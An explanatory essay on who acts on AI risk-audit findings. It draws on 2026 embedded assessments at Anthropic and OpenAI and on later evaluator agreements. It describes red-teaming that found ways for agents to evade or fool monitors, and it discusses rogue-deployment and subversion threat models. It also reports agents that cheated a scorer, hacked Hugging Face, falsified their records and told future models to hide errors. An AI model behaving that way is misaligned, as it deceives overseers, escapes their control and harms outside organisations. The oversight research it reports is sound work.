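# Who Decides After a Risk Audit: Assessors, Governance Bodies and Operators

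## The three roles and the path from a finding to a decision

A risk audit is an examination of an organisation by outsiders who look for ways its work could cause serious harm. Outsiders have examined oil platforms, buildings and banks in this way for decades, and companies that build AI systems have begun to admit them in the last few years. After the examiner reports, someone else has to decide whether to stop, repair or carry on, and the rules often leave it unclear who. In AI the rules are especially sparse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is a proposal for auditing frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. It reports that developers admit outsiders under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

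In an invented example, a company is two weeks from launching a new AI model. Its staff already use the model as an agent, a program that works through long tasks by itself, writing and running code. A monitoring system checks what these agents do and flags anything suspicious. An outside firm spends three weeks in the company's offices and finds that the monitoring covers only the main computing cluster. Researchers run about a fifth of the agents on a second, older cluster, which keeps no record of them. The firm reports this to the company's head of safety but cannot tell her whether any agent has done damage there, because nobody has been monitoring that cluster.

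### Who knows what, and who can do what

The outside firm is the *assessor*, a word that here covers auditors, evaluators, inspectors and consulting engineers. It knows the hole in the monitoring better than anyone, but not what a delay would cost or what the company has promised its customers. It controls its own report and, if the contract allows, whether to publish it. The firm would lose credibility over a false alarm and might lose the client over a true one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors' pay to be independent of their results, but say this is not enough, since an auditor may still suspect that future work or continued access depends on a favourable finding.

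The *operator* is the organisation that runs the activity and would have to carry out any change, which in AI is the developer. Its managers know the systems, the staff and the commercial position, and they control both the engineers and the launch date. If the launch slips, they lose revenue and ground to competitors. They would lose far more if an agent did real damage, but that may never happen, while the losses from a delay are certain and two weeks away. Brundage and colleagues see a structural conflict of interest in this, and mention pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early.

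A *governance body* is a board, board committee or trust with authority over the managers. It can overrule them on anything, but its members know only what managers and assessors tell them. In the invented case, the board's safety committee meets every quarter and next meets in five weeks, three weeks after the launch. Its members could lose their seats and reputations if things go badly. A regulator may also have power over the company, but it is a separate party because its power comes from law and it acts from outside the company.

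### What sort of weakness, and what sort of examination

The gap in the monitoring is a *structural risk*, which here means a risk that comes from how people build and run a system or organisation rather than from a single fault or mistake. One team kept the old cluster, another built the monitor for the new one, and nobody had the job of checking that the two matched.

A real case of the same kind appears in an essay by Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. When an Uber self-driving car killed a person in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressed to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking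 of cutting the unit. Testing the vision system would not have turned that up. (Some writers on AI governance, Zwetsloot and Dafoe among them, use "structural" for something wider, namely the risks that arise from how a technology changes its surroundings and the incentives of the people in them.)

Brundage and colleagues argue that risk at AI developers emerges from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices. An assessor who tests one component and draws a conclusion about the whole commits what they call an abstraction error. A faulty part usually has an owner who can replace it, but a structural weakness is harder to assign because it tends to run across several departments, each of which can truthfully say that its own part works.

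How easily a finding can be dismissed also depends on the kind of examination that produced it. Brundage and colleagues define an *audit* as a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party, which gives assurance that an organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards. An audit therefore needs a statement or standard to check against. Suppose the developer has published a policy of monitoring all internal use of agents, and the assessor finds that some use is unmonitored. The finding is then that the developer's statement is false, and a manager who wants to resist it has to dispute either the facts or the policy.

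*Evaluation* is a broader term, which Brundage and colleagues use for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it. An audit normally includes some evaluation. An open-ended evaluation starts without fixed criteria. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends this kind of exploration, by outsiders as well as staff, because it can find dangers that are not on any list of known risks. However, the findings of an open-ended evaluation are easier to dismiss. If the developer never promised to monitor everything, its managers can accept every fact in the report and still reply that the second cluster does not matter. Many findings about AI developers can probably be dismissed this way for now since, according to Brundage and colleagues, the field has no generally accepted and sufficiently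 detailed set of auditing criteria.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The operator usually writes it, and the assessor or regulator looks for flaws in it. If the developer had argued that its agents are safe to use because the monitor would catch any attempt to tamper with safeguards, the finding about the second cluster would invalidate that premise. The developer would then have to revise the argument, at least if its permission to operate depended on it.

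### The three lines model

Companies outside AI have a standard way of dividing these jobs. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional association, set it out in *The IIA's Three Lines Model*, a position paper issued in 2020 and updated in 2024.

The first two lines are both management. People in first-line roles deliver the product and manage the risks that come with it. People in second-line roles, such as compliance or security specialists, provide expertise on risk, monitor it and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which examines the other two and reports to management and to the governing body (the IIA's term for the highest governance body, usually the board). The governing body oversees all three lines, decides how much risk the organisation is willing to take, and answers to outside stakeholders. External assurance providers, who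 are not part of the three lines, provide further assurance to meet legal expectations or when management or the governing body requests it.

In the invented company, the head of product is first line and the head of safety is second line. The IIA holds that second-line roles are never fully independent of management, even when they report directly to the board. An assessor who tells the head of safety about a finding has therefore informed management but not the board.

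To stay independent, internal auditors do not take decisions that belong to management, and they decline to give assurance on activities for which they are, or recently were, responsible. If a chief auditor takes over part of the company's compliance work, for instance, a qualified third party has to examine that part instead. These limits exist because an auditor who ordered the company to extend its monitoring in March would be judging her own decision when she inspected the monitoring in June. The drawback is that the person who understands the weakness best has no say in how the company responds to it.

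Campos and colleagues apply much the same division to AI developers, with a named *risk owner* for each risk, board-level oversight of senior management, and an audit function shielded from peer pressure. Neither scheme resolves the invented case. The IIA has the board receive and consider the chief auditor's reports but sets no deadline for replying to them.

### Four steps, and a sum

Between the discovery of a weakness and its repair, four things have to happen.

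1. The assessor detects the weakness.
2. The finding reaches someone with the authority to act on it.
3. That person or body orders action.
4. The operator's staff carry the action out.

The first step, detection, depends mostly on access, so an assessor who sees only the main cluster will report that the monitoring works. At the second step, the report may stop with someone who agrees with it but can't act on it. Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the board, the relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators, and give the public a summary.

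The third step requires a judgement about how much risk is too much, and people disagree about who should make it. The IIA says the governing body should. Campos and colleagues think that in principle regulators should set the tolerable level through a democratic process, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does when it requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. They wrote in 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set a tolerance of the kind they describe. They propose setting pairs of thresholds in advance, so that if a measured danger reaches one level, the safeguards must reach another. If the invented developer had decided, before anyone had a stake in the launch, that no model of this capability would launch unless monitoring covered 95% of agent activity, the assessor's figure of roughly 80% would have ruled out the launch.

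The fourth step is needed because ordering a fix does not ensure that it is made. According to IIA-Australia's *Audit Action Close Out* (2025), the global standards for internal auditing require auditors to confirm that management has implemented the auditors' recommendations or its own action plans, and each action is monitored until someone formally closes it.

The four steps sometimes all succeed. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two government bodies that test models before release, found safety issues that developers then addressed before launch.

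Give each step an invented probability, on the condition that the steps before it have succeeded. Say the assessor detects the weakness with probability 0.8, the finding reaches someone with authority with probability 0.9, that person orders action with probability 0.5, and the staff carry it out with probability 0.8. The chance that the operator repairs the weakness by this route is the product:

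0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.29

Now improve the assessor, with more time and deeper access, until detection stands at 0.95:

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.34

Or leave the assessor alone and raise the chance that someone orders action from 0.5 to 0.8:

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.46

Even an assessor who missed nothing would raise the first result only to 0.36. Because the result is a product, improving one factor multiplies it by the ratio of that factor's new value to its old one, and the lowest factor can increase by the largest ratio. The ratio is about 1.2 for the better assessor and 1.6 for the better decision.

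These numbers only illustrate how the steps combine. They are not estimates for AI or any other industry, and the calculation leaves things out. For example, an engineer may hear about the second cluster informally and fix it without an order. Improving one factor can also lower another. If an assessor lists forty small weaknesses to be sure of catching one large one, managers may read the list less carefully, and better detection would then lower the third number.

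Sometimes the right response to a finding is to carry on without issuing an order. *Risk acceptance* is a recorded decision by a named person or body to live with a known risk. For example, the chief executive might sign a page stating that the company will launch with a fifth of its agents unmonitored for six weeks, and giving her reasons. Even if the decision is a bad one, people know who made it.

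The *accountability gap* is a different situation. Someone has identified a risk, and nobody has a duty to act on it or to answer for not acting. In the invented company the head of safety agrees with the finding but does not control the launch. The head of product controls the launch and has not seen the report. The committee that could overrule him meets three weeks too late. Nobody has refused to do anything, and the model launches on schedule. (The phrase also has an older use: *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) applies it to automated decisions for which no human is answerable. Here the humans are all easy to find.)

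*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), a study of the tools available to AI auditors, concludes that accountability as the outcome of an audit is "far from a given reality". Assigning duties early could help, because after an incident the people involved have every reason to blame one another. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends drawing up a table before deployment that names who owns each job, from approving and auditing the deployment to responding to incidents and notifying the regulator.

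### Six questions

One can check an arrangement for such a gap fairly mechanically, in AI or any other field, by asking six questions.

1. **Who receives the finding?** It may go to a manager, the board, a regulator, or several of them at once. *Escalation*, which means passing a finding to someone with more authority because it is serious or because nobody has dealt with it, belongs here too.
2. **Who must answer it, and by when?** A duty to answer without a date is weak when the launch has one.
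3. **Who may refuse, and on what grounds?** Under a *comply or explain* rule the operator must either follow the recommendation or give its reasons for refusing. Other arrangements let it refuse in silence.
4. **Who can stop the activity?** The power may belong to someone who never hears of the finding.
5. **Who checks the repair?** The operator may certify its own work, or the assessor may come back.
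6. **Who outside learns of it?** Customers, insurers, regulators and the public can put pressure on an operator only over things they know about.

At the invented company, the head of safety receives the finding. The contract doesn't require anyone to answer it, so no one needs grounds for refusing. The chief executive and the board could each halt the launch, but neither has read the report. The assessor's engagement ended when it delivered its findings, so the company decides for itself whether the second cluster is fixed. A confidentiality clause keeps all of this from the company's customers.

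## METR's assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

The invented company has a fairly close real counterpart. In March 2026 David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trying to defeat the systems it uses to monitor its own AI agents. Rein works for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that is funded by donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In July and August two of his colleagues and a scientist from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days inside OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to understand why its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face.

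Both engagements were *embedded assessments*, in which outsiders work inside the developer with access to its internal systems, staff or documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) counts them as the first two at any frontier developer. Most public information about them comes from METR, so it largely reflects the assessor's perspective.

### Three weeks inside Anthropic

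An Anthropic employee initiated the exercise. Rein was assigned to *red-team* the monitoring, which meant attacking it on its owner's behalf and reporting what worked. METR (2026) says he covered a subset of the monitoring and security systems, with substantial access to them and to staff who answered his questions. As a general policy, METR accepts no compensation for assessing risks, though it takes free access to models.

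Rein found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. Some let an agent's work escape monitoring, and others let an agent fool the monitor, which is itself an AI model. He rated one weakness as severe because it was reliable, easy to exploit and enough on its own to defeat an entire layer of monitoring. He also suspected that the system contained at least 5 to 20 basic flaws that agents could find.

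He still thought that the monitoring would very likely catch a badly misaligned model (one pursuing aims its developer did not intend) at something, probably within days or weeks. The chance of catching any particular attack was much lower. These two judgements are compatible. Suppose, to invent a figure, that the monitor catches one attack in five. The chance that it catches at least one of ten independent attacks is then

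1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

This is less reassuring than it looks, because a model that had found one reliable trick would keep using it, so its attacks would not be independent. Rein also pointed out that an undetected early attack could prepare the way for a larger one.

In March, Anthropic was protected largely by its agents' poor judgement of how to get around its controls. Rein collected 32 ideas for doing so, half of which a human had judged good and half bad, and asked the agents which were which. The best agent got 59% right, about one standard error above chance. A human researcher who works on monitoring got about 90% on a sample of 12. The agents also knew little about how the monitoring worked. Rein wrote that much of his confidence depended on this lack of knowledge, and that misaligned agents trained on the relevant code could probably get away with critical attacks.

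METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds, in Anthropic's favour, that Rein planned in private, whereas a model has to do much of its planning in written reasoning that a monitor can read. If the monitors had also read Rein's notes, they would have caught him almost immediately.

Anthropic received the findings in a private 26-page report. Some METR staff received a redacted version, so most people at METR know less about the weaknesses than Anthropic does. Anthropic fixed one bug, which had left part of the agents' activity unmonitored, within 24 hours of Rein discovering it. By 25 March, when METR first wrote about the exercise, Anthropic had also patched some of the other weaknesses, and Rein expected security work already under way to address one of his more worrying scenarios.

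METR does not say who at Anthropic decided what to fix, or what would have happened if that person had refused. The fast repair doesn't tell us much about either question, because the people who run the monitoring had every reason to fix an embarrassing bug that left agents unmonitored. A finding that required Anthropic to delay a launch or use its agents less would have been a harder test of whether the company acts on METR's findings.

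METR also concluded that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore had no public statement to correct and could choose whether to fix each weakness.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR published more detail in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed whether the agents these companies used internally could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

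Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). Each company also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. METR first wrote a private report for each company. After the company approved which non-public information could be published, METR wrote the public report.

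METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it robust. METR later explained that agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. On motive, METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had done something egregious to gain long-term power. It expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

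The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR calls an improvement on some of its earlier agreements. They did have other kinds of control:

- A company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- A company could leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out.
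- Each company saw a courtesy draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response to comments.

METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it says that this influenced both the design of the pilot and its judgement calls. It dropped some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

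Avoiding comparisons probably made it easier for four competitors to take part, but it also makes the main conclusion easy to ignore. The conclusion that agents at the four companies, taken together, could plausibly start a small rogue deployment is not about any one company. Rein's findings are more pointed because they are about Anthropic specifically. The process, as METR summarizes it, does not require any of the four to state what it will change.

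### Six days at OpenAI

On 7 July OpenAI began testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, posting over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

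Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that about 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, and agents given these targets looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer instead. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They understood that the attack was outside their task and unethical. The investigators searched the records for agents that had tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it. The attack ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access.

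On 29 July OpenAI agreed with METR and Redwood on seven questions for an investigation. Six covered which models had taken part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and whether they collaborated. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the origin of the behaviour in training, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The investigators could therefore establish what the agents had done, but not whether OpenAI was dealing with the cause. They also could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. The Decoder reports that METR has called for outside experts to be able to run the models and analyse their training data in such investigations.

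The investigators had planned to spend two days on site, 30 and 31 July. OpenAI selected the first 80 or so transcripts (records of what individual agents did and wrote) and provided about 200 more when the investigators asked for a broader set. On 3 August they proposed an even broader set, to check whether they had seen all the relevant activity. OpenAI said assembling it would take too long. The investigators were willing to continue without it as long as their report described the gap.

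During a second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators measured the gap by taking 100 random messages from the board and trying to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. Their draft of 7 August warned that they might be missing important events. OpenAI then ran a larger version of the check, estimated that the investigators had seen roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and invited them back. On 15 and 16 August they received nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for contact with the message board. This time they found the exact action behind 93 out of 100 messages.

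The additional data changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them small experiments as far as anyone could tell. The investigators could not demand the data that revealed this. They could only write, in a report meant for publication, that the data were incomplete. That seems to have been enough here, presumably because OpenAI wanted people to believe the report. An operator that cared less about its credibility could have left the warning in the report and withheld the data.

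The evidence has another limitation that more transcripts would not fix. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (fragments of words), far more than three people could read. The investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind the other 5% or so of the agents in the incident. These analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents whose records they were reading. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that some of the analysis agents lied. The broad outline is probably reliable, because the investigators checked samples by hand and OpenAI repeated the analysis of missing data, but the accounts of what particular agents were thinking deserve more caution.

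METR took no payment, but the investigation used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from over a hundred in the private version. It also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. In return, they could state at the top of the report whether important information was missing, and they stated that none was, except where noted in the text. They say they worried that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

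### What OpenAI changed

The report appeared on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack ended and on the same day as OpenAI's own post-mortem. It records one clear corrective measure: OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal research model and removed its researchers' access to it. OpenAI says only that it did this after the incident, but the investigators could not run the model during their visits, so OpenAI must have taken it out of use by mid-August, and probably before they arrived. OpenAI also paused some of its training that summer, a decision that falls under the company's internal procedures.

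The published report cannot have caused the withdrawal of the model. The private drafts could have influenced other decisions, since OpenAI received the first on the evening of 1 August and five revisions before publication. Wijk and colleagues say their work partly informed OpenAI's post-mortem, which they did not see in advance and did not verify. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether their work also informed the repairs, because the agreement excluded the repairs from the investigation. A simpler explanation for whatever OpenAI did in July is that its agents had just attacked another company.

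### Anthropic's own incidents

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of their test environment. Nine days later Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in which Claude models had reached the internet during tests of their hacking abilities. The models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic explains that it had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, in August the company discovered a fourth case, from January.

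That January case was therefore about two months old when Rein was at Anthropic in March. Even with good access, assessors mostly find what they are assigned to look for. Rein's job was to attack the monitoring of internal agents, not to search old records of cybersecurity tests, so he had no particular reason to come across the case.

Anthropic began its repairs before METR began to investigate. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes the changes the company announced on 31 August, including tighter containment and monitoring, new rules for outside testers, and the transfer of 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. In that announcement, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, METR's independent review was still only planned.

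Anthropic has since signed an eight-week agreement with METR, and they can extend it if both agree. Anthropic says the agreement gives METR wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

METR does not appear to have published any findings from this investigation by early November. Its 5 November report on how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's research came from a separate project, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* NDTV adds that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates in that report.

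### The six questions

Charnock and colleagues note that both engagements were brief, involved few people and covered a narrow range of activity, as one would expect of a first pilot and an investigation of a single incident. The following answers to the six questions are based on METR's accounts of the engagements.

| Question | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July and August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
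| Who receives the finding? | Anthropic, in a private report. METR does not say whether it reached the board. | OpenAI, in successive drafts, and then the public. The terms that METR describes include no route to the board. |
| Who must answer it, and by when? | METR describes no duty to answer and no deadline. | METR describes none here either. OpenAI published its own post-mortem on the same day. |
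| Who may refuse, and on what grounds? | Anthropic could apparently leave a weakness unfixed without giving reasons. | OpenAI could decline requests for data, and the investigators could report the gap. They had no mandate to assess repairs. |
| Who can stop the activity? | Anthropic. Rein could only report. | OpenAI controlled the agents, and Hugging Face could shut them out of its own systems. The investigators could stop nothing. |
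| Who checks the repair? | Anthropic. METR mentions no return visit, though it tentatively plans another multi-company assessment in late 2026. | OpenAI. |
| Who outside learns of it? | The public got a short account in March and a fuller one in May. | The public got a detailed report on 26 August, after OpenAI's redactions. |

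## The embedded assessor agreements of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. As a first step he wanted every frontier developer to give outside assessors "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The assessors would check that a company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and assess whether its models are aligned. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a matching pledge the same day, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

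The ongoing arrangement was new, since METR's visits earlier in the year had lasted three weeks and six days. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that, until recently, developers called in outsiders only after training, shortly before a launch. Apollo Research, a company that studies whether models deceive their developers, argued in late September that tests of a finished model could not have caught behaviour like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

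Employee-level access matters because a developer's claims often depend on records that outsiders never see. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another safety group, gave an example reported by TecnoAndroid. If a model does well on a test of whether it resists shutdown, an outsider needs the training data to find out whether the developer trained it to do well on that particular test.

Anthropic named a partner in less than a week and left most of the terms open. OpenAI took two months to reach four narrower agreements, at least one with detailed terms.

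### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. The deal is not exclusive. Anthropic promised to name more evaluators within weeks, and Accenture will offer the same service to other developers, as ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports.

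The access is broad on paper. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators can observe models during training, speak directly to employees, and follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys its models. Following decisions could be the most valuable of these, because it lets an assessor see what managers do with a finding, which METR's accounts of its own visits mostly leave out.

However, Anthropic wrote that many details were still open, and that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. The company will keep training and releasing frontier models while the evaluators work, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. On those terms, Anthropic does not have to wait for Accenture to finish an evaluation before launching a model.

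Anthropic adds that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility. This fits the three lines model, which keeps auditors out of management's decisions. Anthropic's statement doesn't specify who at the company has to read what Accenture writes.

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic said that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources, and that it was talking to METR about an arrangement in which METR would use its own funds. The eight-week agreement with METR followed. Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence even though it uses its own funds, citing its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

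### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on what would make such arrangements credible. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) comes from an industry group of evaluators and sets out five conditions:

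1. **Independence.** No frontier developer should own or govern the assessor, have other significant business with it, or reward it in a way that depends on its findings.
2. **Several assessors.** Developers should admit organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff.
3. **Transparency.** Assessors should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak to the board promptly and without a filter. The developer may redact only to protect a few listed interests, such as security and personal privacy, and only for a limited time.
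4. **Protection.** Developers should not retaliate against assessors for unflattering conclusions, and assessors need funding that would survive such conclusions.
5. **Access.** Assessors should see what the developer's own senior risk assessors can see, and talk to relevant staff candidly and one to one.

Direct payment does not break the first condition if Accenture gets the same fee whatever it finds. The rule about other business is harder to satisfy, because Accenture makes money by helping companies and governments deploy AI, and Anthropic sells AI. If Accenture does much business installing Anthropic's models for clients, it fails the test, and a bad report on those models would hurt its own sales.

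None of the five conditions requires the developer to respond to a finding, so a developer could meet all five and carry on as before. Most of them concern whether an assessor can reach an honest conclusion and make it known. The signatories call the list incomplete.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November, around the time California sued it over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents of lost control, including the attack on Hugging Face. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training).

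The four assessors have different jobs. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Transluce, a research nonprofit, will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs in post-training, the later stages of a model's training. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes, and will help monitor and debug training runs.

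METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model earns rewards for successful attempts), including any that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. It may also carry out another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as having only "preliminarily agreed" to this.

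The four assessors will write for different readers. Apollo will write for the public. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience. Those researchers can presumably act on a finding about a training run the same day, so Goodfire's findings are unusually likely to lead to a fix. However, outsiders will be less able to tell whether Goodfire found something serious. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, though it is rare in any industry for a company to try to buy its auditor.

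OpenAI's four assessors bring it fairly close to meeting the letter's second condition. But each assessor sees only one part of the company, and a structural risk can be impossible to see from any one part. In the invented company, separate assessors for the training runs and the monitor might both have missed the second cluster.

### Apollo's terms

Apollo has described its agreement in some detail, with OpenAI's permission. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, notes that Apollo gave no start date.

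The work concerns *subversion*, by which Apollo means a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that align and control it or its successors. OpenAI has already seen something similar during training, when GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and misaligned behaviour from users.

In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published before the agreement, the company set out four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently if it is to continue safely. The pilot tests OpenAI's version of them:

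1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. The model has not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

For the first claim, Apollo can examine training data, the reasoning that models wrote during reinforcement learning, and the rewards they received. If models that switched off a safety check regularly earned more reward than models that left it on, the claim is false. The second claim is weaker evidence than it sounds, because earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI found that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Records of ordinary internal use therefore matter for the third claim. The third claim depends on the fourth, because if monitors cannot detect subversive reasoning, Apollo learns little from a year of records in which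 they found none.

Testing stated claims also makes the findings harder to dismiss, as in an audit against a published policy. If Apollo shows that training rewarded subversion, OpenAI has to dispute the evidence or stop claiming otherwise. OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases, so disproving a claim could also remove a premise from one of those cases. OpenAI's internal decision rules determine whether it would then have to stop anything.

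This design limits Apollo's access to the agreed claims and to particular models and periods. Within those limits, OpenAI may withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible or would create a security risk, or to protect intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. This rule is sensible but hard for Apollo to enforce, because embarrassing logs will often also contain trade secrets, and OpenAI knows what is in them before Apollo does.

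Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on the remaining three claims. Each will cover its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to check them.

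So in the worst case, a reader gets a conclusion without its evidence but is warned that the evidence is missing. These terms are better than those of the review that METR and Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI between July and August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

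### What employees say

Apollo's most unusual terms concern conversations with OpenAI employees. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest candidates. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its assessors, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo may not publish information based on a discussion with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

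Suppose an engineer wants to tell Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week to speed up a training run. If she is on OpenAI's list, she can do so. Apollo can then look for the gap in the monitoring records if the week and the model fall within its agreed scope. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to attest. If OpenAI declines, Apollo's readers learn that the company would not confirm something and that this weakens a conclusion, but presumably not that anyone switched off a monitor.

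If she is not on the list, Apollo has to go to OpenAI first. OpenAI may then find out that she approached an assessor before the assessor knows what she wanted to say. An employee who worries about her job would probably keep quiet, and the published terms do not cover how OpenAI would treat her if she spoke up. The AI Evaluator Forum's fourth condition would not help her, because it protects assessors from retaliation and does not mention the employees who talk to them.

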